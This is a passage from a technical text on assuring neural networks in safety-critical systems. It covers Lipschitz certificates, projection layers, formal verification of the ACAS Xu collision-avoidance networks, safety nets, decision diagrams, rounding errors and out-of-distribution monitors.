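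The largest results come from *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026), which trained networks with up to 2 billion weights on ImageNet. The certified column counts images that the network classified correctly and whose radius was at least the stated size.

| Required radius | Correct | Correct and certified |
|---|---|---|
| 36/255 (about 0.14) | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

The best earlier network of this kind certified 14.2% at a radius of 1, so certification has improved. These networks are still much less accurate than ordinary ones. Hu and colleagues do not list an unconstrained network for comparison, but the ordinary ResNet-50 copies described earlier averaged 75.9% on ImageNet, 19 points more than the better of these two. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, a network with 256 million weights got 85.0% right and certified 73.2% at the smaller radius.

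These radii are also small in physical terms. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 values. If each ranges from 0 to 1, a radius of 1 covers changing every value by $1/\sqrt{150{,}528} \approx 0.0026$, which is less than one step on the standard 255-step brightness scale. A passing cloud changes an image far more than that. Lipschitz bounds protect well against small, deliberate changes and sensor noise, but they don't replace tests for glare or dirt.

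A certificate proves that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. If the network misclassifies an input by a large margin, the certificate guarantees the same wrong prediction across the whole neighbourhood. An input far from the training data can also have a large margin, so a large radius does not show that an input resembles that data.

The program that computes the radius can also be wrong. Brau and colleagues report that Tobler and others found exploitable errors in a published certifier. In one demonstration it certified 98.42% of a set of handwritten digits at a radius of 1.58, although altered digits within that distance changed the answer. A common way of calculating spectral norms approaches the true value from below, so stopping early makes $L$ too small and the radius too large. Small errors multiply across layers, so if 32 layers each have a norm of 1.01 instead of 1,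 the bound rises to $1.01^{32} \approx 1.37$. The choice of layer matters too, because *attention*, which language models use to relate words to each other, has no finite Lipschitz bound in its standard form. According to Brau and colleagues, no network built on it has reached certified radii comparable to those of image networks without it.

### Output layers that allow only permitted answers

The simplest limit on an output is a *clamp*, which replaces any value outside a range with the nearest end of the range. When the limits link several outputs, engineers use a *projection layer*. *Pinet* (2025) defines it as a final step that replaces the network's raw answer $y_{\text{raw}}$ with the closest point in the allowed set $C$:

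$$y = \underset{z \in C}{\arg\min} \, \|z - y_{\text{raw}}\|^2.$$

Suppose a network sets the flow from two pumps into a pipe that can take 10 litres per second, and neither flow may be negative. If the network's raw output is (7, 5), the total is 2 too high. The nearest allowed output is (6, 4), which lowers each flow by 1.

A programmed limiter placed after the network would do the same arithmetic, but a network trained with the projection in place can learn to produce answers that are good after the correction. However, if the network and the projection run in the same program on the same processor, one fault can disable both, so a separate limiter gives stronger support for the safety claim. A clamp can also hinder training. While it is active, small changes to the raw output don't change the final output, so those examples provide no information for gradient descent.

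When the allowed set is *convex*, meaning that the straight line between any two allowed answers stays inside the set, projection never moves an answer further from a correct answer in the set. Adding a correct limit of this kind to a finished network therefore does not reduce its accuracy, as measured by that distance. The effect on training is less certain. *Learning Safety-Compatible Observers for Unknown Systems* (2025) describes HardNet, a method that uses a direct formula for linear limits and still allows the network to approximate any function that obeys them. But *Soft-Radial Projection for Constrained End-to-End Learning* (2026) notes that researchers know less about how close training gets to the best solution when the layer changes the raw output a lot.

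There is often no direct formula for enforcing curved limits. *HardNet++* (2026) describes a layer that approaches the allowed set in repeated steps and can make the violation as small as engineers want. Because the layer stops after a finite number of steps, a small violation can remain, so engineers should set the limit slightly tighter than the real one. Few methods handle such limits, and *ENFORCE* (2025) counts only two other methods that handle nonlinear equations and inequalities involving both the network's inputs and its outputs.

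None of these layers ensures that an output within the limits is correct. If the plant needs flows of (2, 8) and the network outputs (8, 2), the projection leaves that output unchanged. In the runway example, a clamp can keep the estimated offset within the width of the pavement, but the network can still output 0 m when the aircraft is 15 m from the line. If the limit depends on a measurement, a faulty sensor also shifts the limit. Setting limits according to the state of the plant needs additional mechanisms, which belong with fallback controllers.

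Projection can hide a failure. It turns a raw answer of (70, 50) into (10, 0), which looks like an ordinary command. The length of that correction is about 78, compared with 1.4 for a raw answer of (7, 5). Engineers should record this length in service and treat a large value as a warning.

### Networks designed to be readable

Some designs leave the output free but restrict the network to a form that a reviewer can read. An *additive model* calculates

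$$F(x) = b + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots + f_n(x_n),$$

where each $f_i$ can be a small network with one input. A reviewer can plot every $f_i$ as a curve, and the curves together describe the whole model exactly. The form cannot express the fact that high load is dangerous only when coolant flow is low, because the effect of load is the same at every flow. Engineers can add functions of two inputs, but 280 inputs have 39,060 pairs, too many to review.

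The curves can also mislead when inputs move together. Suppose two temperature sensors always agree in the training data. A model with $f_1 = x_1$ and $f_2 = 0$ gives the same outputs on that data as one with $f_1 = 3x_1$ and $f_2 = -2x_2$. If the second sensor fails and reads 0 while the true temperature is 50, the outputs are 50 and 150. Which model the engineers get may depend on the random seed, though they can see the difference in the curves. Requiring that neither curve decrease would exclude the second model.

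Koklev cites reviews by Rudin and colleagues that describe several cases in which readable models, including constrained additive ones, were at least as accurate as opaque models when engineers used domain knowledge well. These cases show that a model can be readable without being less accurate, but because they are selected successes, they can't be used to estimate how often readability reduces accuracy. They also provide little evidence about camera images, where a single pixel has no meaning to plot.

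A *concept bottleneck* applies the modular design of the previous section to images, with readable, named concepts as the interface. One network turns the image into a short list of these concepts, such as "person present" and "road wet", and a simpler component makes the decision from that list alone. Engineers can test each concept against labelled images, and an operator can correct a wrong one.

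The names are reliable only if the values carry no other information. The structure forces all information through the named values, but it doesn't keep unnamed information out of them. Suppose the network gives "road wet" a value of 0.81 on a wet road without snow and 0.83 on a wet road with snow. Both count as "yes", so the concept scores perfectly in testing. The second component can still learn to brake harder above 0.82, and the decision then depends on snow, which isn't in the list. Researchers call this *leakage*. Training both parts together makes it more likely, for the same reason that a jointly trained "depth" output may stop measuring depth.

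Engineers can test for leakage by rounding every concept to 0 or 1 before the decision. If accuracy falls sharply, the decision was using more than whether each concept was present, although part of the fall may come from discarding real uncertainty about the concepts. Engineers can also train a small network to predict an unlisted fact, such as whether the image shows snow, from the concept values, and compare its accuracy before and after rounding. Passing only the rounded values when the system is in use prevents this leakage, but a concept can still respond to the wrong thing in the image, as the X-ray network did with the hospital's name.

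### Choosing a constraint and recognising a bad one

Engineers should choose a structure based on the harm they need to prevent. If certain commands are dangerous in every circumstance, a clamp or projection can block them. If the danger is a response in the wrong direction, such as less cooling at a higher temperature, a monotonicity constraint fits. A Lipschitz bound suits a system whose decisions must not change with small disturbances. Readable designs help when the safety case depends on expert review, and they work best with a modest number of meaningful inputs. If no structure can express the required property, engineers can try to prove it for the finished network.

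Enforcing one constraint can break another. Projection onto a fixed convex set preserves a Lipschitz bound, because it never moves two answers further apart, but it can break monotonicity. In the pump example, increasing the raw answer from (7, 5) to (8, 5) changes the final answer from (6, 4) to (6.5, 3.5), so the second flow falls even though neither raw value fell.

The constraint must also be true. Koklev based each constraint's direction on economic reasoning, earlier research and the training data, left doubtful inputs unconstrained, and checked that the order of numerical codes matched their meaning. Even these constraints lowered the score by up to 2.9%, so a lower score alone does not mean a constraint is wrong.

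The pattern of errors can help engineers recognise a constraint that doesn't fit the data. Suppose a machine's vibration is 2 mm/s at 1,000 revolutions per minute, 6 at 1,200, where it resonates, and 3 at 1,400. If a network must never lower its estimate as speed rises, its best estimates by average squared error are 2, 4.5 and 4.5. It underestimates the dangerous peak by 1.5 and overestimates the vibration at 1,400 by the same amount. Unlike error from overfitting, this error appears in the training data as well as the test data. It also recurs with every random seed and is absent from a network without the constraint.

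Engineers should train several copies of the network with the constraint and several without it, then compare their errors across the operating domain. If the constrained copies have larger errors, the constraint may be wrong, or the network may be poorly trained or designed. To find out which, engineers can train the same constrained network on artificial data that obeys the constraint. If it fits that data badly too, the problem is in the training or the design, as with ReLU networks whose output cannot level off. For a projection layer, frequent large corrections on ordinary inputs suggest that the limit excludes correct answers.

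Designers can check before training whether a Lipschitz bound $L$ is too low for a network to fit the data exactly. If two inputs lie 0.1 apart and their correct outputs differ by 1, no network with $L$ below 10 can produce both outputs.

These tests can check a constraint only where there are data. A constraint helps most on inputs that the training set barely covers, because little else determines the output there. Tests are also least likely to expose a false constraint on those inputs, so engineers have to justify it from physics or knowledge of the plant.

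## Proving properties of a trained network and storing exact answers where proof fails

Engineers can also leave a network's structure unconstrained and try to prove a property after training. They specify a range of inputs and a condition on the outputs, and a verification program tries to show that the output meets the condition for every input in the range. Unlike a property built into the structure, the proof does not carry over to a retrained network. A Lipschitz certificate relies on one bound for the whole network. The methods below analyze individual neurons, which takes longer but can prove properties that a single bound can't.

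### Calculating the range of an output

A network with one input and two neurons is enough to show the main difficulty:

$$y = \text{ReLU}(x) - \text{ReLU}(x - 1).$$

Suppose $x$ lies between 0 and 2, and engineers need to prove that $y$ never exceeds 1.5.

*Interval arithmetic* carries a lowest and a highest value through the network. ReLU($x$) lies between 0 and 2. The sum $x - 1$ lies between −1 and 1, so ReLU($x - 1$) lies between 0 and 1. Subtracting the second range from the first gives a lowest value of 0 − 1 = −1 and a highest value of 2 − 0 = 2. The interval [−1, 2] contains every output the network can produce, but it is too wide to prove the limit of 1.5. No input produces the upper value of 2, because the first neuron outputs 2 only when $x = 2$ and the second outputs 0 only when $x$ is 1 or less.

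Splitting the range of $x$ at 1, where the second neuron switches on, solves the problem. Below 1 the second neuron is off, so $y = x$, which runs from 0 to 1. Above 1 both neurons are on, so $y = x - (x - 1) = 1$. The true range of $y$ is therefore [0, 1], and the limit holds. The split works only because each piece has a linear formula. Interval arithmetic on the upper half alone would still give [0, 2], because it ignores the relationship between the two neurons.

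Many verification programs use straight lines as bounds, which keep track of how each neuron depends on the input. For $x$ between 0 and 2, ReLU($x - 1$) is never below $x - 1$ and never above $x/2$. So $y = x - $ ReLU($x - 1$) is at most 1 and at least $x/2$, which is never negative. These lines give the exact range without any splitting. Using 0 as the lower line instead would show only that $y$ is at most 2. Programs therefore adjust the slopes to get the tightest bound they can. In a larger network, the gaps between the lines and the true values add up from layer to layer, and the final bound is often still too loose.

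The usual response is *branch and bound*:

1. Calculate bounds on the output for the whole range of inputs.
2. If the bounds meet the specification, stop, because this is a proof.
3. Otherwise, search for an input that breaks the specification. If the search finds one, stop and report this *counterexample*.
4. If neither step settles the question, split the problem in two. The program can cut the range of one input in half, or assume that a certain neuron is on in one half of the problem and off in the other.
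5. Repeat the steps for each half. The specification holds if it holds in every piece.

Splitting input ranges works well when a network has only a few inputs. When it has thousands, as with images, programs usually split on neurons instead. The process ends with a proof, a counterexample or a timeout, and a timeout is not evidence for or against the property.

### Reluplex and the worst case

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) described a program that could prove properties of networks about ten times larger than earlier methods could handle. The program extends the *simplex method*, a standard way to find numbers that satisfy a set of linear equations and inequalities. Engineers give it the network's equations and the opposite of the property they want to prove. If no numbers satisfy all of these conditions at once, the property holds, and any numbers that do satisfy them are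 a counterexample.

The obstacle is that ReLU is not linear. A program could try every combination of neurons being on or off, but 300 neurons allow $2^{300}$ combinations, which is too many to check. Reluplex instead represents each neuron by two variables, its value before ReLU and its value after, and temporarily allows them to violate the ReLU relation. In the paper's worked example, the output of a small network always equals its input, and the program looks for an input between 0 and 1 that gives an output of at least 0.5. It starts with every value at 0 and raises the output to 0.5. One neuron now has a value of 0.5 after ReLU but 0 before it, so the program raises the value before ReLU to 0.5. That forces the input up to 0.5, and after one more correction all the equations hold.

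The program found this answer without splitting on any neuron. In the experiments, it split on a neuron only after repairing it five times. Splitting on about 10% of the neurons often fixed the state of all the others. Katz and colleagues compared Reluplex with five general-purpose solvers on eight simple questions, allowing four hours for each. Reluplex answered all eight, taking at most 93 seconds on each, and no other solver answered more than three.

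Verification can still become extremely slow. Katz and colleagues proved that the problem is *NP-complete* for ReLU networks. It is easy to check a proposed counterexample by running the network on it, but finding out whether one exists is as hard as many other problems for which nobody knows a method that is always fast.

The proof uses one member of that family, called 3-SAT. A 3-SAT puzzle lists conditions such as "A or B or not C" and asks whether some choice of true and false values meets them all. Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false, so that "not C" becomes $1 - C$. If $q_1$, $q_2$ and $q_3$ are the three terms of a condition, one ReLU neuron can evaluate it:

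$$1 - \max(0,\; 1 - (q_1 + q_2 + q_3)).$$

The result is 1 if at least one term is 1, and 0 if none is. Adding the results for $n$ conditions gives $n$ only if the values solve the puzzle. Extra neurons handle inputs between 0 and 1. A program that could always determine quickly whether a network's output can reach $n$ would therefore solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly.

This result describes the worst case, and a particular trained network may be much easier to verify. Proof time also depends on the size of the input range. For one input to an aircraft network, Reluplex took 6 seconds to prove that the answer stayed the same within a distance of 0.01, and about four hours for a distance of 0.1.

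### What current programs can verify

Researchers compare verification programs every year in the VNN-COMP competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), reports the July 2026 results. The organisers ran 13 programs on computers of equal cost. A correct proof or counterexample earned 10 points, and a wrong answer lost 150.

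The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines straight-line bounds with branch and bound on a graphics processor. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main part of the competition, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Its developers built it in two months with the AI coding assistant Claude Code. The table shows the winner's results on some of the benchmarks.

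| Benchmark | Weights per network | Inputs | Questions settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 | 62 of 62 |
| Small images in ten classes | 575,000–1.1 million | 784–3,072 | 152 of 180 |
| Small photographs in 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
| Generated images of a vehicle ahead | 500,000–68 million | 5 | 20 of 21 |

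The percentages are not directly comparable, because the people who proposed the benchmarks chose how hard to make the questions. For the photographs, they removed the questions that a simple method could prove. But the last row shows that a network with tens of millions of weights can be manageable if only five inputs vary, so the number of weights is a poor guide to difficulty.

The largest network in the competition was VGGNet-16, an image classifier with 138 million weights. The 18 questions about it cover input changes ranging from altering a single pixel to slightly altering all 150,528 input values. The only *transformers*, the type of network behind language models, were very small. The two in the image-classification benchmark have two or three layers and around 70,000 weights, and they classify only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly.

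Engineers can train a network to make proofs easier, but a more accurate network may still yield fewer proofs. One benchmark includes two networks trained this way to classify small photographs, with a permitted change of 2/255 of the brightness range. The narrower network classified 83.5% of the test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN proved that 66.0% were both classified correctly and stable under the permitted change. The wider network classified 85.4% correctly, but the proved share fell to 60.3%. The share of images still undecided at the limit of 1,000 seconds per image rose from 6.6% to 14.3%.

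Verification programs also contain bugs. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a required counterexample, and even the winner gave one. Engineers who rely on a proof should therefore repeat it with an independently written program. It would be better if the verification program wrote out its proof in a form that a much simpler program could check. The organisers say that requiring this is a long-term goal.

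### An aircraft table replaced by 45 networks

The collision-avoidance networks in the competition come from ACAS Xu, a system for unmanned aircraft. The system uses the distance, direction, heading and speed of another aircraft (the intruder) to choose one of five advisories: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong one is 3.

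Developers had calculated the best advisory for each situation in a grid in advance and stored the results in a table of more than 2 GB. Because of concerns about the memory available in certified aircraft computers, researchers trained neural networks to reproduce the table. They used 45 networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Each network has five inputs, six hidden layers with 300 neurons in total, and five outputs, which are scores for the possible advisories. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score. Together the networks take up less than 3 MB.

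Developers had tested earlier versions of the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. That could not rule out a bad advisory somewhere between the tested situations, so Katz and colleagues used Reluplex to check ten properties:

| Property | Networks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit | 45 | Proof for 41, no answer for 4 |
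| 2. In the same situation, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Proof for 1, counterexamples for 35 |
| 3 and 4. If the intruder is close and directly ahead, the advisory is never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proof for all |
| 5, 6, 9 and 10. The network gives one particular advisory throughout a stated region | 1 each | Proof for all |
| 7. If vertical separation is large, the advisory is never a strong turn | 1 | No answer |
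| 8. If vertical separation is large and the last advisory was "weak left", the next is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Counterexample |

The developers accepted the counterexamples to property 2 because the networks have a strong tendency to repeat the previous advisory. The failure of property 8 was a real disagreement with the table. Simulations had also shown this disagreement, and the developers planned to correct it by retraining.

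Property 1 alone took about 110 hours of computing. In the 2026 competition, three programs solved all 186 questions about these networks, with a limit of 116 seconds per question. Some of that gain comes from graphics processors, but the programs also solved questions that Reluplex could not.

The ten properties still cover only a small part of what the networks do. Property 5, for example, concerns intruders between 250 and 400 feet away that approach from one direction. The 177 regions that Păsăreanu and colleagues proved safe, described earlier along with contracts between modules, cover other parts of the same system's input space.

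Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026), in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, show how much such proofs can miss. They compared five of the 45 networks with the original tables, point by point. The networks agreed with the tables 92% to 99% of the time where the table gives "clear of conflict", but only 57% to 70% of the time where it calls for a turn. Not every disagreement is dangerous, since a network may advise a weak right turn instead of a strong one. But the overall accuracy obscures the low agreement on turns, because most situations don't need one.

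### Keeping the table where the network is wrong

ACAS Xu has something that most learned components lack, which is a complete set of reference answers. A *safety net* uses them to correct the network. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, describe the original design, which Damour and colleagues published in 2021:

1. Engineers cut the input space into boxes, using the table's grid values as the edges.
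2. For each box, a verification program tries to prove that every advisory the network can give there is consistent with the table.
3. If the proof fails or takes too long, the engineers keep the table's entries for that box.
4. In flight, the system first checks whether the current input lies in a stored box. If it does, the system uses the table's entry, and otherwise it uses the network.

Suppose a table advises a turn when an intruder is less than 2 km away, but the network advises a turn up to 2.1 km. If each box is 0.5 km wide, the check fails only for the box from 2 to 2.5 km, so the engineers store the table's answers for that box and use the network everywhere else. The network is right in most of that box, but storing all of it only takes more memory, so a failed proof doesn't weaken the guarantee.

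Damour and colleagues tested the design on part of the problem containing 304,000 boxes, with fixed speeds and no time left before the loss of vertical separation. A fast program using approximate bounds checked the boxes first, and slower programs, including Reluplex, handled those it could not settle. The networks agreed with the table about 95% to 96% of the time. The stored entries took up only 39 to 162 kB, but the networks took up 122 to 218 MB.

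Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center simplified the check. They used HCAS, which advises on turns, and VCAS, which advises on climbs or descents. Both are open-source systems based on early versions of ACAS X. They ran each network on every point of the table's grid instead of proving anything about boxes, and stored the correct advisory wherever the network was wrong.

| System | Networks | Stored corrections | Total | Grid points the networks get right |
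|---|---|---|---|---|
| HCAS (40 networks) | 3.22 MiB | 1.54 MiB | 4.76 MiB | 99.65% |
| VCAS (9 networks) | 1.44 MiB | 221.40 MiB | 222.83 MiB | 97.77% |

Both systems would fit in a current flight management computer with 512 MB of memory. On a workstation, they computed each advisory in less than a tenth of a millisecond, and the real system needs only one advisory per second.

The researchers also measured how the network's design affects the number of corrections. They varied the number of layers from two to seven and the number of neurons per layer from 25 to 200, and trained each design five times.

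- Three to five hidden layers gave the fewest errors.
- Widening the layers beyond 50 to 100 neurons brought little improvement in the typical result, but the training runs differed much more from each other.
- ReLU gave fewer errors than two smoother or leakier alternatives, LeakyReLU and GELU. The researchers suggest that it suits the sharp boundaries between advisories.
- Training the network to pick the right advisory, instead of reproducing all the scores, cut the typical number of errors in smaller networks at least tenfold.

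HCAS networks also seemed to have trouble with angles, since −180° and 180° are the same direction but sit at opposite ends of the input range. The researchers propose using the sine and cosine of each angle instead, but have not tested this.

None of these choices affects correctness at the grid points, because the stored corrections cover every error. Le and Cao's objection to picking the best random seed also does not apply here. Christensen and colleagues kept the best of five training runs for each network. This was safe because they checked every input the network would ever receive, which also let them train and test on the same data.

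The saving in memory is less convincing. The paper compares the totals with the 4 GiB needed for a table-based system, but that figure is for the full ACAS X, not the simplified versions. HCAS has 40 × 53,792 grid points, or about 2.15 million, so a plain list with one byte per advisory would take about 2.1 MiB, less than half the size of the safety net. For VCAS, the same kind of list would take about 35 MiB, compared with 223 MiB. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a more compact format for the corrections would shrink the VCAS total to about 20 MiB. A plain list would still be slightly smaller if it used half a byte per grid point, which is enough to distinguish the nine possible advisories.

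The study therefore shows that a safety net can be exact, but not that it saves memory. The full ACAS Xu would have around 1.2 billion grid points for each part of the problem, and even a plain list would be large. It is not yet known whether networks would be right often enough at that scale to make a safety net worthwhile, and the researchers warn against using their figures as size estimates for a certified system.

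Checking points instead of boxes also weakens the guarantee. A real aircraft is almost never exactly at a grid point, so the system rounds each measurement to the nearest one before looking up the advisory. The original tables interpolate between the scores at neighbouring points, which can give a different answer from rounding near a boundary between advisories. The box-based design covers the space between the points but requires formal verification.

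### Compressing the table without a network

Boniol and colleagues compressed the ACAS Xu tables exactly, using *binary decision diagrams*. Such a diagram works like a flow chart in which each question asks whether one binary digit of the input is 0 or 1. It saves space by storing identical parts only once. Its size also depends on the order of the questions. Consider a table that gives 1 when "$x$ and $y$" or "$y$ and $z$" is true. If the first question is about $y$, a single path covers half the table, because the result is always 0 when $y$ is 0. Asking about $x$, then $y$, then $z$ produces a larger diagram.

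They built one diagram for each of the five previous advisories:

1. They numbered the grid values of each input and wrote the numbers in binary, using a code in which neighbouring values differ by only one digit. Neighbouring situations usually have the same advisory, so this helps the diagram to merge them.
2. They recorded which situations lead to each advisory and merged the identical parts.
3. A program searched for a better order of questions. For one table, this cut the diagram from 902,180 nodes to 483,638.
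4. They converted the diagrams to ordinary program code and compared the code's output with every entry in the tables.

Each original table covers nearly 90 million situations and takes 944 MB. The diagrams take between 1.8 and 2.8 MB each, or about 12 MB for all five. Part of this reduction comes from leaving out the scores. A list of the advisories alone, at one byte each, would take about 90 MB per table. The diagrams are still 30 to 50 times smaller than that, and they contain no errors to correct.

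The diagrams were also faster than the networks on small computers. On the slowest board in the tests, an advisory took 7 microseconds on average with a diagram and 514 with a network. The longest single calculation, which a real-time system has to allow for, took 5.8 milliseconds with the diagram and 16.4 with the network.

Diagrams also make verification simpler. Engineers express a property as another diagram, combine the two, and check whether any situation meets the property's conditions but gets the wrong advisory. The property can include relationships between inputs, such as "the intruder is slower than the aircraft", which many network verification methods cannot express easily.

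Boniol and colleagues checked the ten Reluplex properties in this way and found that four of them (1, 2, 5 and 7) fail for at least one of the five original tables. They ask whether the table or the written property should count as the truth. Katz and colleagues had checked properties 5 and 7 only for a previous advisory of "clear of conflict". Both properties hold in that table, so their failures in other tables do not contradict the earlier results. Properties 1 and 2 concern scores, which the diagrams do not contain, so the two checks cannot have been identical. The result still shows why engineers should test a property on the reference data before spending days proving it for a network. If the reference violates the property, either the property or the reference needs correcting.

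The diagrams also work only for one intruder at a time, because they don't store scores. With several intruders, ACAS Xu combines the scores for all of them before choosing an advisory. Adding the scores would take about 15 more binary digits and make the diagrams much larger. Christensen and colleagues' safety nets have the same limitation, because their networks also learn only the chosen advisory.

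For a single intruder, decision diagrams are the better choice on the published evidence. They reproduce the tables exactly, use little memory, and leave no learned component to justify. They depend on having a finished table with large uniform regions. Nobody can write such a table for all the images a camera might produce, so neither diagrams nor safety nets can replace or correct a network that takes images as input.

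### Specifications for camera images

Even when a verification program can handle an image network, engineers struggle to specify what it should prove. They can write "the intruder is between 250 and 400 feet away" as limits on one input of ACAS Xu, but they cannot write "the image contains a pedestrian" as limits on pixel values, because moving the pedestrian slightly changes thousands of them.

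Most of the image benchmarks in VNN-COMP therefore test whether small changes to the pixels of a particular image can alter the network's answer. As with a Lipschitz certificate, the original answer may still be wrong, and the proof covers only images almost identical to the original. One benchmark uses a more realistic change, in which a camera moves through a room, but the movements are as small as 0.01 millimetres or 0.00025 degrees.

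Another approach joins the network to a *generator*, a second network that produces images from a few meaningful numbers. Ladner and colleagues describe a benchmark based on an aircraft that taxis by camera, much like the runway example. The generator takes the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error and two numbers that represent variations in the surroundings, and produces an image for the steering network. The combined network has only four inputs, so engineers can specify a range of positions and headings and try to prove limits on the steering command.

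The proof then covers every image that the generator can produce within that range. It does not cover an image with snow on the runway if the generator never produces one. Engineers have replaced the question of whether the network works on real images with the question of whether the generator produces all the images that matter, which they can answer only by testing.

A correct steering command or advisory also does not guarantee a safe outcome. Katz and colleagues did not prove that aircraft following the networks' advisories would avoid each other, and left that to future work. Such a proof must account for how the aircraft move and how each advisory affects the next input.

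### Rounding errors

Most proofs treat a network's numbers as exact, but computers round them. A network that meets its specification in exact arithmetic can therefore violate it in service. Take the network

$$y = \text{ReLU}(x + 1004) - \text{ReLU}(x + 1003),$$

with $x$ between 0 and 2. In exact arithmetic, $y$ is always 1. Now suppose the computer keeps only three significant digits. At $x = 1.5$, it rounds the first neuron's value from 1005.5 to 1010 and the second's from 1004.5 to 1000, so the output is 10. Real computers keep more digits, but even a tiny error can break a proof when an output lies right at its limit.

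The verification program may round numbers too. Exact arithmetic is typically at least ten times slower, so Reluplex used floating-point numbers. It measured the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and recalculated its equations if the error exceeded one millionth. Katz and colleagues say that these checks increase confidence in the results but do not guarantee that they are correct.

Rounding also complicates the competition. In earlier years, the organisers accepted counterexamples that missed the specification by a small tolerance, so one program could prove a property while another "disproved" it, and both could count as correct. Since 2026, a counterexample's input has had to meet the specification exactly, and the organisers calculate the output with one fixed version of standard software. If the output misses the required condition by no more than 0.0001, the program still earns its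 points, but its answer cannot invalidate another program's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the standard software also rounds, so borderline cases remain uncertain.

Engineers can keep a proof valid despite rounding errors by leaving a margin. If they can show that rounding never changes an output by more than 0.01, then proving that the output stays below 1.49 guarantees that it stays below 1.5. For a network that chooses between advisories, they need a margin between the best score and the next best. The margin must cover the rounding errors of the processor and software in the finished system. Some programs, such as PyRAT, include rounding errors in their bounds when they run on an ordinary processor.

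A safety net that relies on checking individual points can also fail if engineers check the points on a workstation and the aircraft's computer rounds differently. The network may then give a wrong advisory at a point that passed the check, and no stored correction will replace it. Engineers should therefore repeat the check on the aircraft's own hardware. Decision diagrams avoid this problem once the system has matched its measurements to the grid, because after that they only compare binary digits.

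## Detecting inputs unlike the training data

Proofs and tests cover only some of the inputs a network may receive, so engineers often add a monitor meant to detect the rest. The monitor scores each input and raises an alarm if the score crosses a threshold.

The easiest checks examine the system's operating conditions rather than the network's input. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, built three monitors in series around a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. One is a set of programmed rules that compare the aircraft's position and attitude with the operating domain, for instance a distance of 0.08 to 3 nautical miles and a roll of at most 10 degrees either way. Engineers can verify these rules like any other programmed component. The rules can also filter data before training.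 When the researchers applied them to a public set of 12,212 training images, only 64% lay inside the operating domain, and they removed the rest.

Rules about position cannot detect fog or a blurred lens. To detect these, Dario and colleagues calculate each image's brightness, colour saturation, variation in pixel values and number of edges. They raise an alarm if any of the four falls in an extreme range that contained almost no training images, such as the outermost 1%. This can work well for fog, which removes edges. A cow on the runway barely changes any of the four, so detecting it requires a score that reflects the content of the image.

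### Four ways to score an input

The cheapest score is the network's own confidence, with an alarm when it is low. With two classes, scores of 12 and 11 give the same confidence as scores of 2 and 1, because only the difference between them matters. The *energy score* keeps the information about their overall size:

$$E = \ln(e^{s_1} + e^{s_2} + \dots + e^{s_n}).$$

This score is 2.3 for the smaller pair and 12.3 for the larger. A low value suggests an unfamiliar input, because such inputs often produce weaker signals. However, neither score is dependable, because of the overconfidence of ReLU networks described earlier.

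Distance methods compare the new input with the training examples inside the network. Each layer turns an image into a list of numbers $z$, and in the later layers similar images usually have similar lists. The monitor can measure how far $z$ lies from its nearest stored examples or from the average $\mu$ of each class. The *Mahalanobis distance*,

$$d = \sqrt{(z - \mu)^{\top} \, \Sigma^{-1} (z - \mu)},$$

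allows for the fact that some of the numbers normally vary more than others, which the table $\Sigma$ records. Suppose two neurons both average 10 for a class, with standard deviations of 1 and 5, and vary independently. Values of (13, 10) are 3 standard deviations away, but values of (10, 13) are only 0.6 away. The monitor raises an alarm if even the closest class is too far off. This fails when the network gives a strange object the same internal numbers as a familiar one. A network trained only to separate cats from dogs has no reason to represent a fox differently from a dog.

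An *autoencoder* is a separate network that compresses an image into a much shorter list of numbers and then rebuilds the image from them. Training minimises the *reconstruction error*, the average squared difference between the original pixels and the rebuilt ones. The compression has to rely on regularities in the training images, so an image without them should have a high reconstruction error. The method can miss an unfamiliar image that is plain, such as a blank wall, because it may still be easy to rebuild.

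The remaining method records how the neurons respond to the training examples. In the toy network, both neurons are on at (2, 1), but only neuron B is on at (2, 3). If both neurons were on for every training example, the pattern at (2, 3) is new and raises an alarm. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) describes a monitor that stores such patterns in binary decision diagrams, the structure that compressed the ACAS Xu tables. Another monitor, Outside-the-Box, stores the lowest and highest value of each neuron and raises an alarm when a value falls outside that range. A single set of ranges can enclose a lot of empty space, because if all the examples lie near (0, 0) or (10, 10), the ranges also admit (0, 10). Engineers can therefore group the examples first and store a smaller set of ranges for each group.

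### Setting the threshold

A detector's *true-positive rate* is the share of abnormal inputs that raise an alarm, and its *false-positive rate* is the share of normal inputs that do. Engineers usually set the alarm threshold using normal data kept out of training. For a false-positive rate of 5%, they set it so that 500 of 10,000 normal inputs raise an alarm. A more sensitive threshold increases both rates. Using several checks together also produces more false alarms than using one. Four checks that each flag 1% of normal images may together flag up to 4%.

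The true-positive rate is harder to establish because it depends on which abnormal inputs arrive. Engineers can measure it for fog if they have foggy images, but detecting 95% of foggy images does not show how often the detector would flag images of cows.

Even a detector with good rates mostly raises false alarms when abnormal inputs are rare. Suppose that 1 input in 10,000 is abnormal, the true-positive rate is 95% and the false-positive rate is 5%. The share of alarms that are genuine is

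$$\frac{0.0001 \times 0.95}{0.0001 \times 0.95 + 0.9999 \times 0.05} \approx \frac{1}{527}.$$

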